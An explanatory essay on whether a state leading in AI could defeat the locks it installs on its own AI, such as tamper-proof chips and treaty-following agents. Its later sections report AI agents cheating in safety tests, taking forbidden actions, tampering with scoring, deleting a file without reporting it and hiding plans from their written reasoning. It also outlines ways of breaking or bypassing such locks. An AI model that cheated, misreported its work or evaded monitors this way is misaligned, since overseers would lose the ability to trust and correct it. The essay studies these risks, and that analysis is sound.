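# Whether a growing AI leader could later disable the commitment mechanisms it installed

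## Why a leading state might lock its own AI

A lock, or commitment mechanism, is a technical device that a state installs to restrict its own future use of artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers have proposed, for instance, computer chips that will not run forbidden work and AI systems that refuse forbidden orders. A state would install a lock to reassure its rivals. If it expects to pull far ahead in AI, it has reason to fear that other states will attack before it gets there, and a promise not to misuse its lead may do little to calm them. A lock would support that promise by removing the state's ability to break it. But the state's AI keeps improving after the lock is installed, and better AI may give the state the means to disable the lock. Rivals who foresee this have much the same reason to distrust the lock as they had to distrust the promise.

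### The commitment problem

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight. War is wasteful, so before any war there should be some settlement that leaves both sides better off than fighting would. Fearon found two reasons why sensible leaders might still fail to reach one. First, each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that it has an incentive to misstate, so they may misjudge each other. Second, even if they judge each other perfectly, they may fail to settle because no authority above them can enforce a deal. Fearon called this second obstacle a commitment problem. A promise doesn't reassure the other side if the promiser will later have both the power and the incentive to break it.

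*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) gives a simple model of the problem, which a few invented numbers can illustrate. Two states share an income of 100 a year. Each would have an even chance of winning a war. The winner would take all the income from then on, but the war would permanently destroy a fifth of it. Fighting is therefore worth an average of 40 a year to each state (half of 80), so both do better with a peaceful 50–50 split.

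Suppose that one of the two, the leader, has an AI programme that will raise its chance of winning to 90 percent next year. From then on it could expect 72 a year from a war (90 percent of 80), so it will accept nothing less in peace. That leaves its rival at most 28 a year if it waits, whereas it can expect 40 a year by attacking now. The leader could offer the rival the whole 100 this year not to attack, but after six years the rival would be no better off than if it had attacked, and after that it would be worse off. Both would prefer keeping the 50–50 split for ever to a war now. The leader promises to keep the split, but the rival does not believe the promise because it can work out that the leader would gain by breaking it.

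Whether the bargain survives depends on the size of the power shift, the change in relative strength that lets one side later overturn a deal made today. For states that care enough about the future, Powell's model ends in war when

Δ(1 − d) > d

where Δ is the rise in the leader's chance of winning and d is the fraction of the income that war destroys. In the example, 0.4 × 0.8 is 0.32, which is more than 0.2. Had the AI programme raised the leader's chances only to 70 percent, the rival could still have got 44 a year in peace and would have had no cause to attack. Speed matters too, because the model compares what peace saves with the change from one period to the next, and a slow shift gives the two sides time to adjust the split as they go. The exact threshold depends on the modelling. In Fearon's version a war costs each side a fixed sum, once, and very patient states will fight over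 almost any lasting shift.

A war that a state starts now to avoid facing a stronger opponent later is a preventive war. In Fearon's account it takes no greed and no misunderstanding. The declining state need not even expect an invasion, since what it fears is the peace it will have to accept once its rival has outgrown it. Fearon's illustration is 1914. German leaders watched Russian military power grow and dreaded what a stronger Russia would do in the Balkans. Russia might gladly have promised to hold back there, but once it was stronger it would have pushed anyway, so the promise was hardly worth making. (Fearon thinks this fear made Berlin readier to risk war, and doubts that it caused the war by itself.)

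In the same model, a rising state can have an incentive to give away or limit the sources of its new strength, because doing so may spare it an attack. Fearon interprets the old European custom of "compensation" this way. When one power gained territory, the others expected it to let them make gains of their own. An AI lock would serve the same purpose by letting the leader keep its AI while giving up the uses that frighten its rivals.

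### What AI adds

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, apply this reasoning to the United States. A small early lead in AI could compound into a large one, and the leading country might become able to build new kinds of weapons, launch devastating cyberattacks or run unusually effective influence operations. At the extreme, it could gain a decisive strategic advantage, which is superiority so great that a state can impose its preferred outcomes and keep that position. In Powell's terms, that is about as large a shift in power as there could be, and it might come quickly. Patell and Guest add that a government's conduct today is poor evidence of how it would behave once it no longer needed anyone's goodwill, because its leaders or their aims may have changed by then.

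American companies, rather than the government, build the country's most capable systems, but Patell and Guest doubt that this will reassure rivals much. The government can buy what the companies make, and foreign observers may assume the two have close ties anyway. Chinese military researchers, for example, linked the abilities of Google DeepMind, the company behind the Go-playing program AlphaGo, to the power of the American state. Patell and Guest also see restraint as being in the United States' own interest. Even a preventive war that the country won would probably do it serious harm, and during the Cold War it sometimes shaped its nuclear forces for stability even though this reduced its capacity to win.

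These fears are disputed. Patell and Guest themselves call the feared capabilities speculative. To gain a decisive advantage over a nuclear power, a state would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation below disastrous levels, which would require a set of demanding technical conditions to hold. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) contains conflicting views. Fearon, one of the contributors, argues that even AI able to match people at most tasks will not end mutual nuclear vulnerability. Nobody could test a disarming first strike or a perfect missile defence under real conditions, and the defender can respond with decoys, randomised behaviour, computers disconnected from any network, or other ways of delivering a warhead. Karl Mueller argues in the same volume that leaders who expect a rival to become capable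 of a disarming strike may attack to prevent it, whether or not such a strike is possible. Miles Brundage also warns that a state which thinks its deterrent is about to fail may feel an "imperative to strike first".

Estimates of the odds of preventive war vary just as widely. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and co-authors at the high end and Burdette and co-authors at the low end. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes the risk as significant and arising mostly from the commitment problem. These doubts affect how reliable a lock has to be. A rival that felt certain the leader would gain a decisive advantage and use it to crush other states would want something close to a guarantee, while a rival that thought this only possible might accept much less.

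### The proposed locks

The mildest proposal is for chips to report on their own use. Training a large AI model takes large numbers of specialised chips, and each could carry a component that tracks what the chip does and cryptographically signs its reports so that others can verify their source. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes how many devices could combine their records into a single statement, for instance that a model's training used less than an agreed amount of computation, without revealing the exact figure. Such devices could also confirm a chip's rough location or a model's score on a test. In a verification-based agreement, the other states receive only these reports. The chips do not prevent violations, so responding to them is left to those states.

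The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), a design proposed by Petrie and colleagues, goes further by enforcing rules in the hardware itself. It seals an AI chip and a second "guarantee" processor inside one tamper-proof enclosure. The guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world, where it can read the data and instructions going in and out and block work that breaks the rules. The rules might cap the computation used to train any one model, or require several states' approval before a large training run. If someone tries to open the enclosure, a detection system wipes the secret keys the device uses to sign its claims. It could also permanently disable the AI chip by blowing a large number of microscopic fuses. How long such an enclosure would hold out against a determined state remains an open question.

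The guarantee processor's rules can be changed by updating its built-in software. The processor would need a new update at regular intervals (Petrie and colleagues give three months as an example), and without one it would stop the AI chip from running. Whoever approves the updates therefore controls the rules. That could be the chip's owner alone or, as in a ruleset-based agreement, a quorum of states, so that no change goes through without several governments' signatures. Petrie and colleagues want the whole design open to outside inspection and the supply chain monitored to every party's satisfaction, because a rival has no reason to trust a lock that the leader built in private.

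A state could also build the lock into the AI itself. Developers already write model specifications, documents that set out how a system should behave, and train their systems to follow them. Patell and Guest suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into these documents. In the strong version of this proposal, an AI would refuse to help design a weapon for crushing a rival even if its own government ordered it to. A similar proposal, treaty-following AI, calls for AI agents that carry out orders except those that would breach a designated treaty. No one yet knows how to make an AI refuse reliably. Users have often coaxed AI systems into behaviour that the developers tried to prevent, and anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can cheaply undo its training to refuse. A restricted AI system may also help build a later system that lacks the restriction.

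Automatic penalties would leave the leader able to break its commitment but penalize it for doing so. In an escrow arrangement, a third party holds something valuable that the leader forfeits if it reneges. Patell and Guest see AI chips as a promising stake. The United States could house a large number of them in a country it has little control over and keep using them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States reneged. A harsher scheme, which they call automatic degradation, would destroy or lock key American assets once a system detected an American first strike. In both schemes, the penalty has to outweigh what the leader would gain by reneging, and that gain may be very large with a decisive advantage at stake.

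### Four ways out of a lock

A state can try to get rid of a lock in several ways, and a lock that holds up well against one may be useless against another.

The state could break the lock itself by opening the enclosure without setting off the detectors, finding a flaw in the guarantee processor's software, or retraining an AI until it no longer refuses.

A state can bypass the lock by leaving it intact and getting the forbidden result by other means. A secret data centre full of ordinary chips would achieve this, and legal research might too. Patell and Guest point out that an AI barred from threatening uses could still contribute to science in general, and that the state could use the resulting technology to crush a rival without further help from the AI.

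Rewriting means changing the rules with a key that the state already holds, so it requires no attack on the lock. Patell and Guest cite permissive action links, the locks that keep anyone from firing a nuclear weapon without authorisation, as evidence that states can credibly lock weapons. But these locks restrain the individual officer and leave the military as a whole free to fire. A flexHEG would have the same limit if its owner alone approved the updates. Requiring a quorum of states to approve updates prevents the leader from rewriting the rules unless enough of its allies sign.

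A state could openly renounce the agreement by announcing that it is no longer bound and accepting the consequences. Chips that only report how they are used would not physically stop it, but chips that block prohibited uses would still enforce the old rules and might soon stop working without a signed update. The state would have to replace those chips or break into them.

Better AI could directly help a state break or bypass the mechanisms, because both are technical tasks. It could also make the state too strong for others to punish, letting it renounce its commitments with little consequence. This effect is less direct but could matter as much.

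### Where things stand in late 2026

All of these locks are still proposals. Petrie and colleagues were confident in April 2025 that some variant of the flexHEG is technically feasible, but they listed several unsolved engineering problems and expected early versions to compromise on security. In February 2026, Patell and Guest repeated an estimate that the technology might still need "several years" of development. They wrote that escrow and automatic degradation are far outside what American security policymakers would now consider.

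Diplomacy has not got as far as locks either. The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, as part of a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). President Donald Trump was publicly rejecting AI guardrails at the time (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026). During President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States that month, the two governments agreed to hold another round in November and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to *Urgent* (2026) from Xinhua, China's state news agency.

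Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI when they met again in Shenzhen on November 19, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both sides accepted that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither government has explained how that would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026), and neither has announced any device, inspection or penalty to back it. Bessent also called a continued American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and in the same week Washington tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. Trump and Xi are due to meet again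 in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

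## The case that a lock only postpones the commitment problem

On the most pessimistic view of locks, a state whose power keeps growing cannot bind itself for long. Even if AI progress never made a lock easier to defeat, it would make the forbidden acts more rewarding, so the leader would eventually gain by breaking the lock. At best, the lock would give the rival a few more years to act on its fears.

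The idea behind this position is much older than AI, but Patell and Guest supply most of the modern argument for it. They draw a milder conclusion, that restraint may well be achievable when the rival is unsure what the leader can or will do.

### Earlier arguments about self-binding

Thomas Hobbes gave a very short version of this argument in chapter 26 of *Leviathan* (1651). He thought that the sovereign, the person or assembly that makes a country's laws, does not have to obey them, because it can repeal any law that troubles it. He reasoned that anyone who can be free at will is already free, so "he that is bound to himself only, is not bound".

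The argument that a lock only postpones the commitment problem covers a chip whose rules the leader can update alone. It does not cover a chip whose updates need other governments' signatures, because the leader is then bound to those governments too. To extend the argument to such a chip, a pessimist has to add that a strong enough leader could release itself without any right to do so, by breaking into the chip or forcing its partners to sign.

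Economists had a similar dispute about central banks. When a government promises low inflation and workers and firms agree wages on that basis, the government can briefly raise output by allowing more inflation than it promised. Workers and firms learn to expect this, so the country ends up with high inflation and no extra output. One proposed remedy was a contract that penalises the central banker for inflation. McCallum (1995), in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence*, objected that such contracts "merely relocate" the motive to renege, because the government and the central bank together still face it. A lock on AI could likewise replace the temptation to misuse the AI with a temptation to remove the lock.

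Other economists replied that relocating the temptation can help if the government finds it expensive to change the arrangement. Jensen (1997), in *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation*, built that expense into a model. In a single round of the game, inflation comes to

b / (1 + φΛ²)

where b is inflation without a contract and φ is the weight the government gives to the cost of changing the contract. Λ is a number above 1 that depends on how much the government values output and how strongly output responds to surprise inflation. If b is 4 percent and Λ is 2, setting φ at 1 brings inflation down to 0.8 percent, and setting it at 10 brings it down to about 0.1 percent. Inflation reaches zero only if φ is infinite.

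Jensen found that costs of this kind make the ideal policy harder to sustain when the game repeats. The government keeps its word partly because it fears the high inflation that would follow a broken promise, and the contract makes that prospect less unpleasant. In a reply to Jensen, Rotondi (2000) showed that the costs need not be prohibitive if the central banker can build a separate reputation for low inflation. Driffill and Rotondi went further in *Delegation of Monetary Policy*, arguing that delegation lets some economies whose governments care relatively little about the future sustain zero inflation when they otherwise could not.

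A lock can help even if it only shifts the leader's temptation from breaking a promise to removing the lock. It helps when removal is harder or more damaging for the leader than breaking a bare promise would be. The pessimist's best answer is that the central-bank models assume the temptation stays constant. A government gains roughly as much from surprise inflation in one year as in the next, so a fixed penalty can keep deterring it. But the leader's gain from escaping an AI lock could multiply within a few years and outgrow a fixed penalty.

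A lock may also give the leader new reasons to look for a way round it. Acemoglu and Robinson's *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* (2008) models what happens when a country changes its political institutions, for instance by becoming a democracy. The reform reduces an elite's legal power, which gives the elite an incentive to invest in other kinds of power. These can offset the reform partly or, under certain conditions, completely. The democracy may survive and still choose economic institutions that favour the elite. Similarly, an AI lock could stay in place while the leader built up other means of getting what the lock forbids.

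### The tying-hands game

Patell and Guest set out the leader's problem as a game between two states. The leader may be restrained, in which case it gains nothing by dominating its rival, or aggressive, in which case domination is worth V_D to it. The rival cannot tell which. The game then has three steps:

1. The leader chooses a penalty, m, that it will suffer if it ever dominates the rival. Political scientists call this tying one's hands.
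2. The rival sees the penalty and decides whether to start a preventive war, which would cost each side c.
3. If the rival holds off, the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage and decides whether to use it. Domination would cost the rival V_B, which is more than c, so the rival would sooner fight than submit.

The solution comes from working backwards. An aggressive leader with a decisive advantage would get V_D − m by using it and zero by holding back. It therefore holds back only if

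V_D ≤ m

When this condition holds, the rival can work out that neither kind of leader will attack, and it keeps the peace.

A leader's acceptance of the penalty does not show the rival whether that leader is aggressive or restrained. An aggressive leader accepts it as readily as a restrained one, because refusing would bring on a war. Patell and Guest find one exception. An aggressive leader that fears leaving its advantage unused more than it fears an early war might refuse the penalty and so reveal that it is aggressive, but only if the penalty exceeded V_D by at least the cost of the war. In most cases, then, the rival's safety depends entirely on the size of the penalty.

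The same game can model a technical lock if m stands for everything the leader would lose by getting free, including the resources it spends defeating the lock and any punishment that follows. Patell and Guest separately discuss foreclosure guarantees, arrangements that would make domination impossible, but they also describe these as a particularly strong form of tying hands.

### What growth does to the bargain

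A cost that restrains the leader today may not restrain it later, which Patell and Guest call the "power shift problem." If AI makes a country far richer, for example, a forfeit that now looks enormous may come to seem trivial.

The invented numbers in the table illustrate how quickly this could happen. Domination is worth 10 to the leader when it installs the lock, and that value doubles every year after that. The third column keeps the cost of escape at 50. The fourth halves the cost every year, on the assumption that better AI also makes the lock easier to defeat.

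| Years since installation | Gain from domination (V_D) | Cost of escape, if fixed | Cost of escape, if halving yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 20 | 50 | 25 |
| 2 | 40 | 50 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 80 | 50 | 6.25 |

If the cost of escape is fixed, the promise fails in year three, when the leader can gain 80 at a cost of 50. If the cost falls over time, the promise fails in year two. A stronger lock adds little time when the gain grows this fast. Raising the fixed cost to 100 delays the failure by one year, and raising it to 500 delays it until year six. A cost that started at 50 and grew by half every year would also fail in year six. The promise would hold permanently only if the cost of escape kept pace with the gain.

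Escape might also become easier in ways that don't involve attacking the hardware directly. Patell and Guest discuss "active shields", weapons built so that they can fire only in response to an attack. Such a weapon has to detect attacks from sensor data, which its owner could try to fake. The owner might also secretly build replacements without the restriction. Better AI would probably help a leader do both.

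Growth can also reduce the penalties other states impose for breaking a commitment. States that break their word usually lose trade, allies and reputation. Other states can impose these losses because they will all have to deal with each other again. If one country gained a decisive strategic advantage, the others could no longer punish it, just when they needed to. Patell and Guest think the country would still have some reason to keep its word, since it might prefer prospering among willing partners to ruling over resentful ones, but they doubt this would be enough to make its promise credible.

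Punishment at home looks no more dependable. American voters may not want to punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country seems to benefit. Patell and Guest suggest giving Congress a larger say over first strikes, which would make it politically riskier for a president to act alone. But the law would have to cover new kinds of weapons. A 2014 bill that never passed would have required consultation before a "significant armed conflict", which it defined as a combat operation involving members of the armed forces and lasting more than a week. A strike with AI-derived weapons might involve no troops and last less than a week.

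### Why a rival might attack before the lock fails

A lock that will fail in year three gives the rival a reason to attack in year zero only if the rival's chances in a war get worse while it waits. If those chances stayed the same, the rival would do best to enjoy the peaceful years and attack just before the lock failed. But the leader's AI keeps improving, so an attack gets harder every year unless the lock also forbids the leader to use AI in its own defence.

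Take again the two states that share an income of 100 a year, where an immediate war is worth an average of 40 a year to the rival. Suppose the lock keeps the leader to an even split for three years, after which the leader's strength leaves the rival with at most 28 a year. Suppose also that one year of AI progress cuts the rival's chance of winning a war from 50 to 30 percent. An attack after that year would be worth only 24 a year, less than the rival could hope for even after the lock failed, so its choice is between attacking at once and never attacking. If it waits, it gets 50 a year for three years and at most 28 a year from then on. By the end of the sixth year, it would have received at most 234, against an expected 240 from attacking at once, and the gap would grow every year after that.

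A rival would still choose to wait if it cared mostly about the next few years or if its military position was going to hold up. For a patient rival whose position is deteriorating, the lock only postpones the problem, because the rival still has an incentive to attack.

### Why an expensive gesture would not help

A leader might hope to prove its good faith by paying a large cost in advance, as states sometimes do to make threats believable. A government that mobilises its army in a crisis, for example, bears an expense that a bluffing government might not want to bear. Political scientists call this a sunk cost because the state cannot recover it, whatever it does later.

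Patell and Guest show that sunk costs fail to distinguish restrained leaders from aggressive ones when a decisive advantage is at stake. Suppose a preventive war would cost the leader 40 and domination would be worth 80 to an aggressive leader. A restrained leader would pay up to 40 to prevent the war. An aggressive leader would pay up to 120, because peace would let it avoid the war and dominate its rival later. An aggressive leader will therefore make any payment that a restrained leader would. The payment also doesn't change what the leader prefers once it has the advantage, because the money is already spent.

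The same reasoning applies to instalment costs, such as the upkeep of a foreign military base, which a state pays over time however it later behaves. An aggressive government would spend billions on secure chips and international inspectors if that gave it enough quiet years to pull ahead. The rival should therefore learn little from the price of a lock, so any reassurance has to come from what the lock prevents.

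### Changes of government

The leader's intentions may change after it installs the lock, a risk Patell and Guest call the type shift problem. Even without a change of government, officials may develop new ambitions as domination comes within reach. A rival may assume by default that they will, because no official has ever held that much power.

A rival that puts the chance of facing an aggressive leader at p will wait only if the expected cost of domination is no more than the cost of war:

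p ≤ c / V_B

If the rival would lose 40 from war and 100 from domination, it can tolerate up to a 40 percent risk of domination. Suppose a restrained leader has a 10 percent chance each year of turning aggressive and staying that way. The risk then passes 40 percent in the fifth year. If the rival would lose 400 from domination, perhaps because its state would cease to exist, it can tolerate only a 10 percent risk, and the risk passes that level in the second year.

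A lock can restrain whoever is in office, which is its great advantage over a promise. Patell and Guest present type shifts as a threat to the tying-hands bargain, but in their game a shift does no harm as long as the penalty, m, is at least as large as the gain from domination, V_D, because even an aggressive leader then holds back. The danger comes when the gain outgrows the penalty, or when the new government values domination more than the rival had allowed for. The rival must then rely on the leader's good character, though it last had reason to be sure of that character years earlier.

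Mervyn King, then governor of the Bank of England, similarly argued in *The Institutions of Monetary Policy* (2004) that decision-makers cannot bind their successors, because nobody can enforce a collective decision on the people who will make the next one. Institutions can only discourage departures from an announced path. He also thought it undesirable to bind successors completely, since nobody can describe in advance every situation they might face. A government asked to install a permanent AI lock could reasonably make the same objection, so states may accept only locks they can undo.

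### Whether a second lock would help

One obvious fix is a second lock that protects the first. Patell and Guest sketch one for automatic degradation, the scheme that would destroy or disable American assets after an American first strike. The scheme could also take away the United States' existing AI systems if monitors caught it developing unrestricted ones outside the scheme. They consider this addition much more speculative than the basic scheme.

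The leader might defeat the second lock the same way as the first, such as by feeding its sensors false data or working outside their range. A third lock could guard the second, but it would face the same threat, and whoever can remove the top lock has power over all the locks beneath it. Hobbes noticed a similar chain in constitutional law. Some lawyers held that only parliament could control the common law. He answered that if anyone else has the right to dissolve parliament, that person also has the right to control it, and therefore "to control their controllings".

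Adding locks delays escape, but each additional lock adds less delay. In the earlier example, where the gain from domination starts at 10 and doubles every year, a single lock with an escape cost of 50 fails in year three. Ten such locks, with a combined escape cost of 500, fail in year six, and a hundred fail in year nine. These figures assume that the leader bears the full escape cost of every lock. If the locks share a design flaw, the delay would be shorter, because a leader that finds the flaw can open the hundredth lock almost as easily as the first.

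If the leader has to get past every layer, however, the arrangement lasts as long as its most durable layer. The regress would therefore end with a single layer that the leader's growth did not weaken, or one that grew stronger along with the leader. The leader would also have to be unable to bypass that layer.

Progress in AI does not by itself give the leader keys held by other governments, but a much stronger leader might steal them, coerce the governments that hold them, or break into the chips that check the signatures. A rival's nuclear arsenal might also constrain the leader as it grows. If Fearon is right that AI will not end mutual nuclear vulnerability, the leader can never safely ignore that arsenal. In that case, though, the leader would not gain a decisive advantage over that rival in the first place, and there would be much less need for the lock.

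The pessimistic position therefore rests on the factual claim that no available layer is independent of the leader's growth, which logic alone cannot establish. Hobbes showed that a sovereign cannot be bound by rules it can repeal, but whether a future AI leader will be able to "repeal" a particular device depends on the device.

### Premises that the other positions reject

The argument assumes that AI progress increases the gain from escaping the lock faster than it strengthens the lock. Supporters of treaty-following AI reject this assumption. They hope that a more capable AI committed to an agreement would also be better at keeping its successors to it, so that growth would strengthen the lock.

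Pessimists also assume that the lock has to last indefinitely. People who favour temporary locks think it need only last until the strategic situation changes, for example because the rival catches up. They add that if the lock failed visibly, the rival would have time to respond. Pessimists, however, assume that by then no response would be effective.

Supporters of mutual inspection argue that a leader can reassure other states without a device that physically restrains it. If those states can detect a violation while they are still strong enough to punish it, the leader may never become strong enough to ignore them. Anyone who thinks a lock only postpones the problem has to assume that the leader will become that strong anyway, either because its power grows too quickly or because it hides the growth.

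The pessimist also assumes that a leader able to escape the lock will want to. McCallum's point about relocation supports the pessimist, but his paper also argued that a central bank with no means of binding itself need not give in to the temptation to inflate. A government might similarly refrain from domination without any lock, although a rival whose survival was at stake would find it hard to rely on this.

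Finally, the rival has to be fairly confident that the danger is real. Patell and Guest point out that the rival may doubt whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States is on course to get one, and whether the United States would use it to crush other countries. If the rival gave each of these a 50 percent chance, given the ones before it, the overall risk would be 12.5 percent. The rival in the earlier example would go to war at 40 percent, so at 12.5 percent it would wait even if it expected the lock to fail. But 12.5 percent is more than the 10 percent that a rival facing the end of its state would tolerate in the same example. For that rival, even a lock that might fail could keep the peace if it lowered the risk by a few percentage points.

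## The case that AI bound by an agreement could bind its successors

AI systems would be doing much of the work that makes the leader stronger. If those systems keep to an agreement and refuse to help anyone break it, the leader can't use them to disable the commitment mechanism. If they also refuse to build successors that lack this restriction, each advance in AI makes the systems upholding the agreement more capable. This challenges the argument that a commitment mechanism only postpones the commitment problem, which assumes that the leader can use its growing AI capability however it likes, including against the mechanism.

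### How treaty-following AI would work

*Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, contains the most detailed version of this proposal. Two or more states would sign an "AI-guiding treaty" and deploy AI agents that refuse orders that would breach it. The treaty might forbid cyberattacks on a rival's critical infrastructure, for example, or automated AI research that runs too fast for people to control. Before accepting a goal or taking an action, an agent could reason through five steps:

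1. It looks for ways in which the goal, or its plan for reaching the goal, might breach the treaty.
2. It finds the relevant provision and works through the plausible readings.
3. If the text is unclear, it consults other international law or the rulings of a tribunal named in the treaty.
4. It estimates how likely the action is to be a breach and compares that with the legal risk the treaty allows.
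5. If the risk is too high, it refuses and looks for a lawful alternative.

In Patell and Guest's tying-hands game, a growing gain from domination can eventually outweigh the penalty. A treaty-following agent, however, bases its decision only on whether the action is lawful, so the size of the gain doesn't affect it. The gain still tempts the government, which may try to change the agent or do without it.

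Without such a restriction, AI would probably make a state's promises less credible than they are now. A government that wants to break a treaty today needs officials to carry out the breach, and some of them may object, leak the plan or worry about prosecution. *Treaty-Following AI* points out that an obedient AI "henchman" would do none of these things. It might even breach the treaty without orders if it judged that its government would benefit. Other states could not easily tell whether the government had ordered the breach, so a government that had meant to comply would struggle to prove it.

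More capable agents should be better at understanding a treaty, though they could still break it. Researchers anonymously entered AI-written submissions in the 2025 Jessup competition, an international contest in which law students argue an invented case. The submissions earned average to superior scores, but the judges found their substantive legal analysis weak. States could also write much longer treaties for more capable agents, with separate rules for individual military bases or data centres and for technologies that don't exist yet.

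### How well models keep to rules now

The best available evidence on rule-keeping comes from tests of whether AI agents cheat at ordinary work. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests run by the AI security company Gray Swan, gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing boundaries the agent should respect. One agent, asked to free up space in shared storage, deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

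According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each in 4.1 percent, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. The spread suggests that developers' choices make a large difference to how often models cheat, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to train an AI to keep a treaty.

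Tests with explicit prohibitions gave worse results. In July 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute reported on cheating in its cybersecurity tests. It defined cheating as going outside the permitted scope or doing something the rules expressly forbade. All five models tested cheated, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. When asked about it afterwards, they called it wrong less than half the time. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat, and the institute treats its figures for cheating as lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed some cases.

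Some of this happened even though the models knew the rules. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then took them anyway, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions it treated as acceptable. A treaty-following agent that reasoned this way could work through all five steps and still reach the answer its government wanted.

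Stricter instructions reduce cheating by AI models but don't eliminate it. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. With no warning against cheating, the models cheated 33 percent of the time. The strictest instructions listed the forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, which reduced the rate to 8.5 percent. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four showed signs of cheating more when told not to. Some of the cheating shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the systems that ran the test.

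None of these tests involved a model trained to follow a treaty, so they may understate what is possible. But they also involved much less pressure than a government could apply. A government could keep trying, rephrasing a forbidden request, hiding its purpose or dividing it among many agents. If each attempt had an independent 0.8 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of a hundred attempts would succeed is 55 percent. The real odds could be much higher or lower, since a model's average behaviour on office tasks is a poor guide to how it would respond to a determined owner.

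Cheating in ordinary work may still be a warning sign. InternetUA describes Anthropic research from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the view that such cheating signals trouble where the stakes are higher. But a model that behaves well when little is at stake might not refuse an order to help win a war.

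### The succession problem

Even an AI that never broke the treaty would be out of date within a few years. Its government would want a better one and would probably use the existing AI to help build it. The succession problem is that if the new system lacked the restriction, the commitment would have lasted only one generation.

The proposed solution resembles a proof by induction, in which a mathematician shows that the first item in a series has some property and that each item passes it on to the next. The first AI keeps the treaty, and each system helps build the next only if the next carries the same guarantee. The guarantee has to include this rule about successors, or the second system could obey the rest of the treaty while helping to build an unrestricted third.

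For this to work, system n has to refuse even when its government badly wants an exception, and it has to be able to tell whether its successor carries the guarantee. The two systems also have to interpret the treaty the same way. And the government has to need system n's help, because a refusal achieves nothing if engineers can easily finish the job without it.

Large projects create a further difficulty because thousands of agents might each do only part of the work of building a successor. *Treaty-Following AI* warns that each agent could judge its own task lawful even though the combined result breaches the treaty. An agent that only cleans data, for instance, might never learn that the finished system will lack the restriction. At least some agents would therefore need to see the whole project and have the power to stop it.

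Giving treaty-bound AI agents power over their successors would be risky. *Treaty-Following AI* asks whether a treaty could make the agents that work on government AI research responsible for keeping later models compliant. It leaves the question open because the agents might need so much access and authority that few states would agree, and a faulty agent could misuse both. Another option is to certify particular models and lock them against changes, but someone would still have to decide whether to certify each replacement.

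### How small failures add up

Suppose that each generation has a chance f of failing to pass on the guarantee, and that a failure is permanent. After n generations, the chance that the guarantee has survived is

(1 − f)ⁿ

The table shows how quickly small failures accumulate.

| Chance of passing on the guarantee at each step | After 5 generations | After 10 generations | After 20 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
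| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99.0% | 98.0% |
| 99% | 95.1% | 90.4% | 81.8% |
| 95% | 77.4% | 59.9% | 35.8% |
| 90% | 59.0% | 34.9% | 12.2% |

If the guarantee has a 99 percent chance of surviving each step, there is almost a one-in-five chance that it will be gone by the twentieth generation. In the earlier example, a rival that feared the end of its state would tolerate only a 10 percent risk of domination. If losing the guarantee meant domination, the risk would exceed 10 percent at the eleventh generation. With a new generation every three months, that would take less than three years.

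The failure rate could change over time, however, and the case for this position depends on it falling. If it started at 1 percent and halved with each generation, because each AI was better than the last at checking its successor, the guarantee would have about a 98 percent chance of lasting forever. If the rate instead doubled with each generation, because each successor was harder to check, the chance that the guarantee was still intact would drop below half after six generations.

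Developers might also be able to catch and reverse failures. Because software can be copied exactly, they could keep an older, trusted system and use it to examine each new one before release. If these checks caught nine out of ten failures, a 1 percent failure rate per generation would fall to 0.1 percent, and the chance of the agreement surviving twenty generations would rise from 82 to 98 percent. But the checks would help much less if the old system had the same blind spots as the new one, which is likely when one developer trains both in similar ways.

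### Whether an AI can check a more capable successor

Each system would have to judge another that may be better at almost everything, including hiding its intentions. AI researchers call the general problem scalable oversight. Here, the checker has to distinguish an AI that keeps the treaty from one that keeps it only while somebody is watching.

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and a checker can read it, but it may not reflect how the model reached its decision. *Treaty-Following AI* reviews research in which larger and more capable models gave less faithful accounts of their reasoning on many tasks. In other experiments, models penalised for openly planning to misbehave learned to leave the plans out of their written reasoning. Future systems may reason in strings of numbers that people can't read. A model that is very good at legal reasoning might also justify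 a breach so well that nobody could find the flaw.

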